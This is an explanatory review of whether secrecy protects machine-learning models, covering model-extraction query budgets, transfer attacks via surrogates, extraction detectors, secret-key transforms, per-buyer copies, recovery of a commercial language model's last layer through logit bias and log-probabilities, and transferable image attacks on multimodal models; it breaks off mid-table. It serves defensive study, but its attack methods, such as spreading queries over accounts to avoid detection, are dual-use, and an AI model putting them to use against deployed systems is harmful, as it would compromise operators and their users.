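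This takes a very large number of queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that MAZE and DFME, two attacks of this kind, need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. In figures that Oliynyk and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, one attack used 20 million queries, or 400 for every picture in the training set, and its copy reached 94.0% accuracy against the target's 95.5%. With labels only, the same method reached 87.9% after 8 million queries. Another method's copy reached 84.7% after 13 million queries with probabilities, but only 29.6% after 6 million with labels.

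Oliynyk and colleagues needed far fewer queries because they didn't train a generator against the target. They used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to make pictures resembling those in CIFAR-10, and ranked them by how useful the target's answers were likely to be. With 10,000 queries, for which the target returned only labels, their best copy reached 78.5% accuracy, or 84% of the target's accuracy. Operators who cap queries can therefore no longer assume that an attacker without data needs millions of them.

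However, these pictures were related to the target's data, because the attacker had to know the target's classes to generate suitable ones. Knockoff Nets works without that knowledge. Testing on generated pictures can also lead the attacker to overestimate the copy's accuracy. After 1,000 queries, one copy correctly labeled 95% of the generated pictures set aside for testing, but only 66% of real ones.

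Unrelated photographs work less well when the attacker can make fewer queries. In the published attacks on CIFAR-10 that Oliynyk and colleagues compare, about 8,000 label-only queries with unrelated pictures gave a fidelity of 32% in one case and 71% in another. With 30,000 queries, fidelity was between 78% and 84%. Relevant data helps a lot when queries are limited. In their own tests, which used 10,000 queries without ranking the pictures, fidelity was 91% with CIFAR-10's training pictures, 85% with similar photographs and 73% with generated ones.

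Knowing the target's architecture did not always help. With only 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 itself, a smaller ResNet-18 copied a ResNet-34 target with 82.5% fidelity, compared with 78.7% for another ResNet-34. The researchers advise attackers to choose an architecture that suits the data they have instead of matching the target's.

These budgets come from particular attacks, and a better attack might need fewer queries. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that current theory cannot quantify the fundamental limits of extraction. Developers therefore have no general way to calculate a safe number of queries.

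### Attacks that never query the target

Some attackers prepare their inputs entirely on models they own, without copying the target model. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Naseer and colleagues trained a generator to alter pictures slightly, using paintings, cartoons or medical images, and then applied it to ImageNet photographs. No pixel changed by more than 10 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and the altered photographs fooled ImageNet classifiers up to about 99% of the time.

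That figure is the highest in the study. The attacker also needs more than the paintings, because the generator has to train against a surrogate classifier. If that classifier was trained on photographs like the target's, the attack is easier than the term "cross-domain" suggests.

A later comparison in *NAT* (2025) found weaker effects. It tested several attacks of this type on nine classifiers that identify bird species, aircraft or car models. The classifiers were right 90.8% of the time on unaltered pictures. The 2019 method lowered this to 70.7%, Beyond ImageNet Attack, a 2022 method designed for targets outside ImageNet's subjects, lowered it to 50.9%, and the new method in *NAT* lowered it to 40.9%. Although the paper proposes a competing attack, its results suggest that the 2019 method fails on most pictures against classifiers like these.

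Success also varied by target. Beyond ImageNet Attack lowered one aircraft classifier's accuracy from 92% to 29%, but lowered one car classifier's only from 93% to 70%. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot tell how vulnerable it is. Repeated attempts help here too. The *NAT* method reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 18.0% with ten attempts per picture and to 12.4% with 40.

All these figures are for untargeted attacks, which count any wrong answer as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacked model must give one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 80" for a stop sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, describes a 2017 study of large image classifiers in which untargeted attacks transferred easily but targeted ones rarely produced the chosen label on a second model. Training the surrogate on unrelated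 data makes targeted attacks even harder. A surrogate trained only on animal images has no output for "speed limit 80", so the attacker can't simply push an image towards that label. Secrecy therefore gives more protection against an attacker who needs a specific answer than against one who only wants the model to fail.

### Varying the data source, architecture and class balance

A real attacker may have data on the right subject but from a different source. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tested this situation by varying the surrogate's data source, architecture and class balance, separately and together. They collected pictures from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling cats from dogs, men from women, and bicycles from motorbikes. They used these pictures to train 72 models with three architectures and four class balances, and ran about 13,000 tests.

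Architecture made the largest difference. Attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, even if one was trained on Bing pictures and the other on Google pictures. With different architectures, most attacks almost always failed. The researchers allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, 15 times the change in the stop-sign example, so a tight limit on the changes does not explain the failures.

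TI-FGSM, the only attack in the set designed to transfer, was a partial exception. It beat the others in most cases and succeeded almost every time in half of the men-and-women cases. Most of the other attacks were older, and when the surrogate and target had different architectures, they sometimes did worse than simple edits that require no surrogate, such as covering part of the picture with a black square.

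Class balance also affected how easily attacks succeeded. If a model learns from four pictures of women for every picture of a man, an attacker can easily make it mistake a man for a woman, but the reverse is very hard. This could favour attackers in practice, because malware and hate speech are usually the rarer class in training data, and attackers want them to pass as the common one.

Attacks also succeeded less often against more accurate targets. They transferred poorly on bicycles and motorbikes, which the models almost never confused, and much better on men and women. *Attackers Can Do Better* found that more accurate targets were easier to copy with high fidelity, because copies learn correct answers more readily than mistakes. Improving a model's accuracy could therefore reduce the success of transferred attacks but also make the model easier to steal.

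The two search engines supply pictures of the same subjects, so this experiment does not test unrelated data. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, preprint, July 2026) does not test it either, but it complicates the result on architecture. Its targets included seven language models that read a written description of a network connection and judge whether it is an attack. The attacker never queried these models and could change only what a sender controls, such as the number of bytes sent.

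Li compared three surrogates across eight combinations of language model and dataset. On average, attacks prepared on a logistic regression, which has one layer of weights like the stop-sign model, succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 50.1% for a surrogate made of decision trees and 49.6% for a small neural network. An attacker with suitable data could therefore use a very simple model, very different from the target, without lowering the average success rate. Individual results varied more. Against one language model, attacks prepared on the decision trees succeeded 59% of the time and those prepared on the logistic regression 40%.

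These attacks may succeed less often on real networks. The success rates are averages over changes of 5%, 15% and 30% of each feature's range, and Li treats 30% as an upper bound that a real attacker might not manage. Li also didn't check whether the altered traffic would still work as an attack.

The tree-based surrogate was much less useful against a conventional neural network, where its attacks succeeded 1% to 6% of the time on four of the five datasets. So hiding the architecture can protect one target but do little for another. Fidelity didn't predict which targets would be protected. On one dataset, the surrogate agreed with another tree-based model on 93% of inputs, but only 8% of attacks transferred. On the same dataset, 54% of attacks on language models succeeded, even though those models agreed with the surrogate on at most 68% of inputs in any dataset.

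### Detecting extraction queries

An operator can try to stop an attacker from copying a model by refusing queries that don't resemble the model's normal inputs. Atli and colleagues built such a filter by training a classifier to distinguish the model's training pictures from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. The filter checks each query separately, so an attacker can't get around it by spreading queries over many accounts.

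The filter worked very well for specialised targets. For traffic signs and retina scans, it caught 99% of the attacker's photographs and accepted 99% of legitimate ones. For bird species, both figures were 93%. It did equally well on all three when the attacker's photographs came from a different public collection. But for the classifier of everyday objects, it caught only 63% of the attacker's photographs and rejected 44% of legitimate ones, which would make the service unusable.

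If the operator refuses every query the filter flags, an attacker who sends 100,000 photographs gets about 1,000 answers from the traffic-sign classifier and 37,000 from the everyday-object classifier. Attackers using unrelated pictures have usually needed far more than 1,000 answers, but 37,000 may be enough to make a fairly good copy, at least of a model with few classes.

The filter depends on the attacker's data differing from the target's. An attacker who collects unlabelled pictures of traffic signs sends the same kind of query as an honest customer, and Atli and colleagues expect any filter of this type to do no better than chance against such queries. They consider this attacker realistic, since search engines and data vendors supply pictures on almost any subject. Relevant pictures also produce better copies with fewer queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* argues that a monitor should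 not flag its Stable Diffusion pictures either, because it would then also flag honest customers.

Other defences also have limits. PRADA, an earlier detector, checks whether the distances between queries follow an unusual pattern. This can expose some artificially generated inputs, but it does not catch the Knockoff Nets attack. Query caps and charges slow attackers but also burden honest customers. Oliynyk and colleagues also tested two defences that change about 1% of the labels a target returns. In most cases, the copy's performance fell by no more than one percentage point.

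None of these measures affects an attacker who prepares the attack on a surrogate without querying the target. The first input the operator receives from the attacker is the finished attack, and a slightly altered traffic sign still passes a filter that checks only the picture's subject.

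## Experiments that measure how much secrecy lowers attack success

The protection that secrecy provides can be measured as the success rate of a white-box attack on a model minus the best success rate of an attacker without access to the model's weights and architecture. If a white-box attack fools a classifier on 90% of images and the best attack without access fools it on 60%, secrecy lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points.

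The measured drop in attack success depends on which attacks researchers use. Experiments overstate the benefit of secrecy if the transfer attack is weak and understate it if the white-box attack is weak. The comparison is fair only if both attackers have the same limit on how much they can change an image.

### Transfer attacks on 163 classifiers

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested transfer attacks using 181 image classifiers, about half of them defended. Eighteen served as surrogates for nine attacks against the other 163. The attacks could change each pixel's brightness, on a scale of 0 to 255, by up to 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. The surrogates were trained on the same datasets as the targets, which makes them better than most out-of-domain surrogates.

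The table shows the highest average error under any of the nine attacks. Error is the share of all test images that the target gets wrong, including those it would get wrong without an attack.

| Targets | Error without attack | Highest error, undefended surrogate | Highest error, defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12 undefended models | 5.98% | 98.43% | 95.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 66 defended models | 12.28% | 16.89% | 29.47% |
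| ImageNet, 68 undefended models | 24.22% | 71.09% | 56.15% |
| ImageNet, 17 defended models | 28.34% | 32.01% | 36.49% |

Secrecy gave the undefended CIFAR-10 models almost no protection. No attack can cause more than 100% error, so white-box access could have added at most 1.57 points to the 98.43% error rate that an attacker achieved without it. For the undefended ImageNet models, the same calculation gives a maximum of 28.91 points.

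Transfer attacks did much less damage to the defended models, but these models also resist white-box attacks, so this result alone does not show that secrecy protects them. On CIFAR-10, secrecy protected the defended models more than the undefended ones only if a white-box attack would raise the defended models' error above about 31%.

### White-box and transfer attacks on the same models

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* allows a more direct comparison because it reports both kinds of attack on the same four defended classifiers. The attacks used 500 photographs that all the models had originally classified correctly, and could change each pixel by at most 4 on a 0–255 scale. For each classifier, the transfer column gives the best result among attacks developed on the other three, using either of two methods.

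| Defended target | White-box success | Best transfer success | Value of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 8.8% | 23.4 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 2.2% | 12.0 points |
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 13.8% | 28.2 points |
| Swin-B | 32.4% | 5.4% | 27.0 points |

Secrecy therefore lowered attack success by about 23 percentage points on average. The true effect may be larger, since the white-box attack took only ten steps and might have succeeded more often with more. It may also be smaller, because each transfer attack used a single surrogate and a real attacker could combine several.

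On these photographs, secrecy protected undefended models more than defended ones, though the reverse may be true on CIFAR-10. Seven attacks prepared on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled that network 94% to 100% of the time, but the best of them fooled three other undefended classifiers only 14.3% of the time on average. If white-box attacks work as well on those three, secrecy lowered the success rate against them by at least 80 percentage points.

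That protection nearly disappears when the attacker can make larger changes and has a better surrogate. With changes of up to 16 out of 255, the best method fooled the same three classifiers 71.9% of the time. When the researchers prepared the attack on an undefended ConvNeXt-B instead of the ResNet-50, it fooled the other classifiers 95.5% of the time, so secrecy lowered the success rate by less than 5 percentage points. The researchers warn that changes this large can damage the picture enough to confuse any model, so some of these successes may not come from weaknesses that the models share, though they still benefit the attacker.

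How much secrecy lowers attack success therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model. A developer who tests with one surrogate and a strict limit on changes to the input could find that secrecy lowers attack success by 80 points, and then face an attacker against whom it lowers success by only 5.

### Attackers who use defended surrogates

Many earlier tests of transfer attacks used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they are. On defended CIFAR-10 models, Fenaux and colleagues found that the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points of error, while the best attack from a defended surrogate added 17.19. Using only undefended surrogates would have overstated how much secrecy protects these models by about 12.6 points.

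The effect is smaller when averaged over all nine attacks, but it is in the same direction. Fenaux and colleagues report in the study's published summary that defended surrogates added 8.1 points of error to defended CIFAR-10 models, compared with 2.5 points for undefended surrogates. Matching the surrogate to the target also helped the attacker against undefended models, where undefended surrogates added 71.4 points and defended ones added 19.3.

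An attacker can get useful results from a surrogate whose defence is public, mediocre and different from the target's. Fenaux and colleagues used each of ten defended CIFAR-10 models as a surrogate, ranging from the weakest to the strongest under white-box attack. The surrogate's strength did not reliably predict how well attacks built on it transferred, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

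*Defense That Attacks* found an even larger advantage for defended surrogates. Defended targets classified 48.09% of images correctly after attacks prepared on undefended surrogates, but only 13.16% after attacks prepared on defended ones. Attacks prepared on defended surrogates also worked better against undefended targets, leaving 26.58% accuracy compared with 32.88%. This second result conflicts with that of Fenaux and colleagues, perhaps because *Defense That Attacks* allowed changes of up to 16 out of 255, four times the limit that Fenaux and colleagues used for similar photographs.

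Purification is another defence, designed to remove harmful changes from an image before it reaches the classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested eight purifiers, from simple blurring to diffusion models that add noise to the image and then reconstruct it. An attack that was prepared without taking the purifiers into account succeeded between 5% and 33% of the time. An attack prepared on a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model, succeeded against the other eight between 58% and 96% of the time. Each altered image for this second attack took about 2.3 minutes to prepare.

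In this experiment, however, the attacker had the weights of the classifier behind the purifier, and only the purifier was secret. The result shows that hiding the choice of purifier gives little protection once the classifier's weights have leaked. Success also depended on which purifier the attacker used to prepare the attack. Attacks prepared on a simple averaging filter succeeded less than 10% of the time against three of the diffusion purifiers.

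The paper repeats this test on a system that answers questions about pictures, with only the image-processing component kept secret. For two of the three defended versions, the success rate of attacks prepared on another defended version was within about 2 points of the white-box rate. For the undefended version, secrecy lowered attack success by more than 32 points. So keeping a component secret offers little protection if a closely related component is public.

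### Keeping the defence itself secret

If attackers do better with a matching surrogate, a developer might gain by not revealing whether the model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues study this as a game between two players. The developer deploys a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker prepares the attack on a defended or an undefended surrogate. For one of the nine attacks, VNI-FGSM, the target's error on ImageNet is:

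| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The attacker tries to maximize the model's error rate, and the developer tries to minimize it. If the attacker always used a defended surrogate, the developer would deploy an undefended model, because its error rate would be 34.84%, compared with 36.41% for a defended one. But the attacker would then switch to an undefended surrogate and raise the error rate to 58.16%. Either player would give the other an advantage by always making the same choice, so both do best by choosing at random with the right probabilities.

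Let q be the probability that the developer deploys the undefended model. The attacker can expect the following error:

- with an undefended surrogate, 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q)
- with a defended surrogate, 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

If one of these were higher, the attacker would always use that surrogate. The developer therefore chooses the q that makes them equal:

30.01 + 28.15q = 36.41 − 1.57q

q = 6.40 / 29.72 ≈ 0.2153

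At this value, either surrogate gives an error of 36.07%. The same method gives a 5.28% probability that the attacker uses the undefended surrogate.

If the developer has to announce which model it uses, the attacker chooses an attack to match. The error rate is then 58.16% for an undefended model and 36.41% for a defended one, so the developer chooses the defended model. Revealing that choice raises the error rate from 36.07% to 36.41%, a difference of 0.34 percentage points, or about 17 of the 5,000 test images.

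Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both datasets. Disclosure did not increase the error an attacker could cause in seven of the 18 cases, and increased it by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in the others. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the increase was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. The increase is this small because an attacker who knows nothing can guess that the model is probably defended. Secrecy helps the developer much more if the attacker guesses wrong. In the VNI-FGSM example, an attacker who uses an undefended surrogate against a defended model causes 6.40 points less error.

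Even the 0.34 points have little to do with resisting attacks. The errors in the game include mistakes on unaltered images, and the undefended ImageNet models make fewer of those. Subtracting these mistakes leaves the error that the attack adds:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 33.94 points | 1.67 points |
| Defended surrogate | 10.62 points | 8.07 points |

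By this measure, the defended model is better against both surrogates, so the developer should always deploy it and loses nothing by revealing that choice. Concealment helps in the original game only because it lets the developer sometimes deploy a model that is more accurate on ordinary images.

The game also requires a transparent developer to commit to one model. A developer could instead announce that it sends 21.53% of inputs, chosen at random, to an undefended model. The attacker would know the probabilities but not the result of each draw, and could still cause no more than 36.07% error. The only secret would be the random draws, which the developer can freely replace.

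Other omissions matter more in practice. The attacker in the game gets one attempt, but a real attacker could prepare one image on each surrogate and send both. The developer can only choose whether to defend the model, although Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a mixture of very different defences might make concealment more valuable. Most importantly, the weights stay secret throughout, so the game measures the value of hiding one other fact about the model rather than the value of hiding the weights.

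### Input transforms with a secret key

Some defences scramble each input with a secret key before the model classifies it. Taran and colleagues used the simplest version, in which the key determines a new order for the pixels. They trained a classifier on the reordered images and tested it with attacks prepared without the key.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the attacks caused 92% to 100% error on ordinary classifiers but 9% to 18% on classifiers with the secret order. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that is harder to classify, the simplest attack caused 60.6% error without the secret order and 27.5% with it. The secret order also raised the error on unaltered clothing pictures from 7.5% to 11.5% in one of the two networks tested.

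The key has a very large number of possible values, since the 784 pixels of an MNIST image can be arranged in 784! orders. However, a query attack does not require the key. Taran and colleagues tested only attacks that use gradients and left other methods for future work.

*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) introduces a more complicated transform called LINAC. For each image, LINAC trains a small neural network to output the colour at each pixel position. A secret 64-bit key determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the pixels. The classifier then receives the numbers from the small network's middle layer instead of the original colours. The transform takes about as much computation as running a large image classifier.

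The researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything except the key, including the classifier's weights. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the classifier was right 93.08% of the time with the correct key. With 100,000 randomly chosen keys, its accuracy averaged about 30% and never exceeded 57%. A wrong key was therefore a poor substitute for the right one, and the researchers turned to attacks that avoid the key altogether:

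| How the attacker prepared the images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| On an ordinary classifier | 81.91% |
| On ten LINAC classifiers with other keys | 75.64% |
| On ten LINAC classifiers modified to give usable gradients | 51.17% |
| On one adversarially trained classifier | 39.20% |
| On all 23 surrogates | 37.04% |
| With a trained replacement for the secret transform | 35.32% |

The method in the last row, which Rusu and colleagues call Parametric Bypass Approximation, needs the classifier's weights. The attacker puts a new network in place of the secret transform, keeps the classifier's weights fixed, and trains the new network until the classifier labels ordinary images correctly. The attacker knows every part of this combined model, and can therefore compute its gradient and use it to make adversarial images for the real system.

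Attackers without the key made the classifier mislabel nearly two thirds of images. That left accuracy at about 35%, so knowing the key could lower it by at most another 35 points. The defence worked better, with accuracy at 61.23%, when the attacker's limit applied to the total size of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel.

The same bypass defeated Block Pixel Shuffle, an earlier defence that uses a secret key to rearrange pixels within small blocks. Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates had left its accuracy at 69% under the limit on total change, and the bypass reduced it to zero. Anyone who had tested the defence only with those surrogates would have concluded that the key added up to 69 percentage points of accuracy under attack.

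Block Pixel Shuffle is closely related to the scheme by Taran and colleagues, who anticipated this kind of bypass but ruled it out by assuming that the attacker cannot see the system's internal values. Their defence therefore depends on keeping more than its key secret, because a leak of the classifier's weights would give an attacker the information needed for the bypass. Rusu and colleagues designed LINAC to survive such a leak, but they assume that the attacker cannot obtain the defended model's answers to chosen inputs, which a public service provides.

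Keys for these schemes are also harder to replace than cryptographic keys, because the classifier has to be trained on images transformed with the new key. Taran and colleagues suggest giving every self-driving car its own key, and acknowledge that this makes training more complex than for a single shared classifier.

### Different copies for different users

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense that doesn't require retraining. In its scenario, a company sells a model to many buyers, one of whom wants to attack another. For example, the owner of a self-driving car might search for an altered road sign that fools their own car, then put it where other cars will pass. If all the cars run the same model, every sign that fools one fools the rest.

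The seller trains one model and modifies it differently for each buyer. In one version, the seller secretly chooses a partner for each class and adds 0.8 times the partner's score to that class's score. Suppose the original model gives an altered stop sign a score of 0.6 for "stop" and 0.4 for "yield". In the attacker's copy, "yield" has "stop" as its partner, so its score rises to 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.88 and the copy outputs "yield". In the victim's copy, "stop" has "yield" as its partner, so its score rises to 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.92 and the copy still outputs "stop".

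A second version adds to each copy a separate component that changes the scores according to hidden patterns in the image. These patterns draw the attacker's search towards weaknesses that exist only in that copy. Zhang and colleagues tested the component on German traffic signs, with attackers who could see only the labels their own copy returned. Only 0.5% of the attacks also worked on another copy, compared with 6.5% when the seller trained each copy separately. Accuracy on ordinary traffic signs fell from 95.8% to about 95%.

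The seller can produce new copies almost for free. With ten classes, there are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to assign the partners. Buyers who work together can search for an image that fools several copies at once. Zhang and colleagues found that the protection declined gradually as more buyers worked together.

Another weakness of the partner scheme's formula is that any image the original model misclassifies with enough confidence fools every copy. Suppose the altered sign makes the original model give "yield" a score of 0.95 and "stop" only 0.05. In the victim's copy, "stop" then scores 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.81, which is still less than 0.95, so both copies report a yield sign. The attacks in the experiment look for the smallest change that alters the label, so they tend to end close to the decision boundary, where the copies differ most. An attacker who goes further past the boundary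 could do better, although seeing only labels makes it harder to tell how far to go.

The copies also share one underlying model. Zhang and colleagues rely on remote servers or protected hardware to hide it from the buyers. If a buyer extracts the weights from a device, they can remove the modification and prepare attacks on the shared model.

### Replacing a leaked version

After a leak, a developer can train a replacement model, but the attacker still has the old one and can use it as a surrogate for developing attacks on the replacement. The old model makes a very good surrogate because it has the same purpose as the new one, and usually the same training data and a similar architecture.

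The 6.5% success rate against separately trained copies suggests that replacing a leaked model with a separately trained one could stop most attacks prepared on the old version. But those attackers saw only labels, while someone with a leaked model can compute its gradient. Zhang and colleagues compared the gradients of two separately trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and found quite a high cosine similarity on average. In Katzir and Elovici's experiment, the networks differed only in their random starting weights, and attacks prepared with full access to one succeeded against another 36% of the time.

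Replacing a leaked model does little good if attacks built on public surrogates already work. Transfer attacks caused 98.43% error on undefended CIFAR-10 models, so an attacker would hardly need the leaked version. In the LINAC experiments, an attack using ten classifiers with other keys reduced accuracy from 93.08% to 75.64%, which shows roughly how useful an old version would be after the developer changed the key. An attack using a single adversarially trained classifier unrelated to LINAC reduced accuracy to 39.20%.

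Developers can also train several versions of a model together, with a penalty for shared weaknesses. According to Zhang and colleagues, the computation required grows with the square of the number of versions, and the experiments they cite produced only two models in one case and six in another. If a company switched at random among six versions, an attacker who had one of them would still have the right one a sixth of the time.

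### Query limits and records of past queries

Fenaux and colleagues assume that operators can stop most query attacks by limiting how often each user can query the model. Whether this works depends on how many queries the attack needs and how many accounts the attacker can open. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attack on a car's classifier might take about 10,000 queries, and treat up to about a million as feasible for an attacker with their own copy. If each account were limited to 1,000 queries a day, 10,000 queries would take ten days from one account or one day from ten. A million would take ten accounts 100 days.

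A query limit can therefore make a long search impractical without preventing a short one. It also does not restrict someone who has the model on their own device, unless the device counts the queries.

An operator can respond sooner by recording what each user sends. Many query attacks start with one image and repeatedly change it slightly to find where the label changes. A detector can store a short fingerprint of each recent query and raise an alarm when a user sends many queries that are nearly the same. Ordinary users seldom send near-identical photographs, but a video camera constantly sends near-identical frames, so the detector suits services that receive single photographs better than those that receive video.

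Attackers can try to avoid the alarm by spreading their queries over several accounts. The operator can counter this by comparing queries across all users, which takes more storage and increases the risk of false alarms. Attackers can also make successive images less alike, although they then learn less about the boundary from each answer.

Query limits and detectors can at best reduce an attacker's success to that of the best transfer attack. For the undefended CIFAR-10 models, the error rate under that attack is still 98.43%, so restricting queries would have almost no effect. For the defended models, it is 29.47%, and stopping query attacks from exceeding that rate may prevent substantial damage.

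## Tests on commercial systems and records of leaks

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers could see the target's weights and only withheld them from the simulated attacker. A company that sells access to a model hides the weights from everyone outside the company, and can also filter inputs, limit queries and update the model without notice.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues ran an early test on commercial systems in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They had services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google train classifiers of handwritten digits, without knowing what models the services had built. They queried each classifier, trained a surrogate model on its answers and used the surrogate to alter more digits to fool it. All three classifiers misread most of the altered digits. Reading digits is an easy task, however, and later tests have targeted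 language models and models that accept images as well as text.

### Recovering the last layer of a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it reduces the text so far to a list of internal numbers, whose length is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores to probabilities.

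A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its hidden width, the number of values in each of its internal vectors. LLaMA 7B, which Meta released to researchers in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a hidden width of only 4,096. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this difference to recover the last layer of commercial models from their answers.

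Suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden width of 2. The attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores:

| Token | Secret weights | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third column of scores is twice the first plus the second. The scores for any further prompt will also be a combination of the first two columns, because all four scores are computed from only two internal numbers. The attacker concludes that the hidden width is 2.

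The attacker can also use the first two columns of scores as their own last layer, with weights of 1 and 3 for token A, 2 and 1 for B, 3 and 4 for C, and 0 and 5 for D. With internal numbers of 2 and 1, this layer gives exactly the scores for prompt 3. The real model's internal numbers were 5 and 5, but the attacker cannot find this out. The attacker's layer equals the real one multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, which mathematicians call recovery up to a linear change of basis.

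Real scores contain rounding errors, so no response is an exact combination of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into independent directions and measures how much each contributes. The contributions drop sharply once the remaining directions reflect only rounding error. For Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a hidden width of 2,048, the drop appeared once the researchers had slightly more than 2,048 responses. The method gave the right width, or missed it by one, for five of six public models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

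Commercial services did not return every token's score. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and let customers add a bias to the scores of up to 300 tokens. An attacker could add 10 to the scores of four unlikely tokens to bring them into the top five with the most likely token. For example, if one of the four then had a log-probability 8 higher than the most likely token's, its original score must have been 2 lower. By repeating this for other tokens, the attacker could work out all the scores for a prompt, apart from a constant added to every score, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

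OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

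OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage, at a total cost of $16, and stopped there to protect the other models' weights. Price was hardly an obstacle, even though the babbage attack took up to 40 million queries. A limit of 1,000 queries a day per account would have been a much larger obstacle, because 1,000 accounts would have needed 40 days to make 40 million queries.

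OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers point out that the attack costs about ten times as much if customers can't set biases and see log-probabilities in the same query. Hiding the log-probabilities does not stop it. An attacker who can still set biases can adjust them until the model outputs a different token, and the most efficient version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score. Removing the bias setting would prevent the attack, but some customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as restricting a model to certain words.

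### One layer is not the model

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, it holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. An attacker who knows only this layer can't compute the gradient that a white-box attack needs. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, and no obvious way to extend their method to the one below. The attacks on small ReLU networks recover every layer, but they don't work on models of this size and design.

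The last layer reveals the model's hidden width, which often indicates its approximate size. OpenAI had withheld such details about GPT-4, partly for safety reasons. The result is therefore better evidence that outsiders can learn a model's secret architecture than its secret weights.

Khilar's 2026 follow-up, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, examines how much an attacker could learn in principle. Just before the last layer, modern language models rescale their internal vector to a fixed length. The possible vectors therefore lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into an ellipsoid. Carlini and colleagues had shown that the ellipsoid's shape narrows the unknown matrix to a rotation, but they had no efficient method for using it. Khilar carried out this recovery on a toy model with a hidden width of 64, and the remaining error was no larger than the computer's rounding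 error.

No attacker can find the rotation itself from the model's outputs, because the rotation doesn't change any of them, as in the pair of networks that Gupta and colleagues constructed.

Khilar also tested random noise as a defence. The attack found the correct width even when the noise was about as large as the scores, but the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise.

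Khilar, an independent researcher, examined the layer below in a second toy model. The inputs varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions, and 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output. Khilar argues that the attack stops at one layer for this reason, not because a technique is missing. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because an attacker doesn't need weights that never affect the output. Khilar leaves open whether the result holds for realistic architectures.

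### Image attacks on multimodal models

An attacker who wants to fool a commercial model can work without its weights by using a public model as a surrogate. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text. Their surrogates were three public versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts each picture or caption to a list of numbers, and the lists for a matching pair are close together.

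The attacker starts with one picture, such as a butterfly, and chooses a second, such as a person in bed with cats, that the commercial model should describe instead. A program then changes each pixel of the first picture by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, to bring it close to the second picture and its captions according to all three CLIP models. The program measures closeness in several of the models' later layers and randomly switches off parts of the models during the search, so that the result depends less on the details of any one of them. The search takes about four minutes per picture on a single graphics card and sends no queries to the commercial model.

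The table compares this method's success rates on commercial services with those of M-Attack, an earlier method that uses the same three surrogates.

| Target | M-Attack | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
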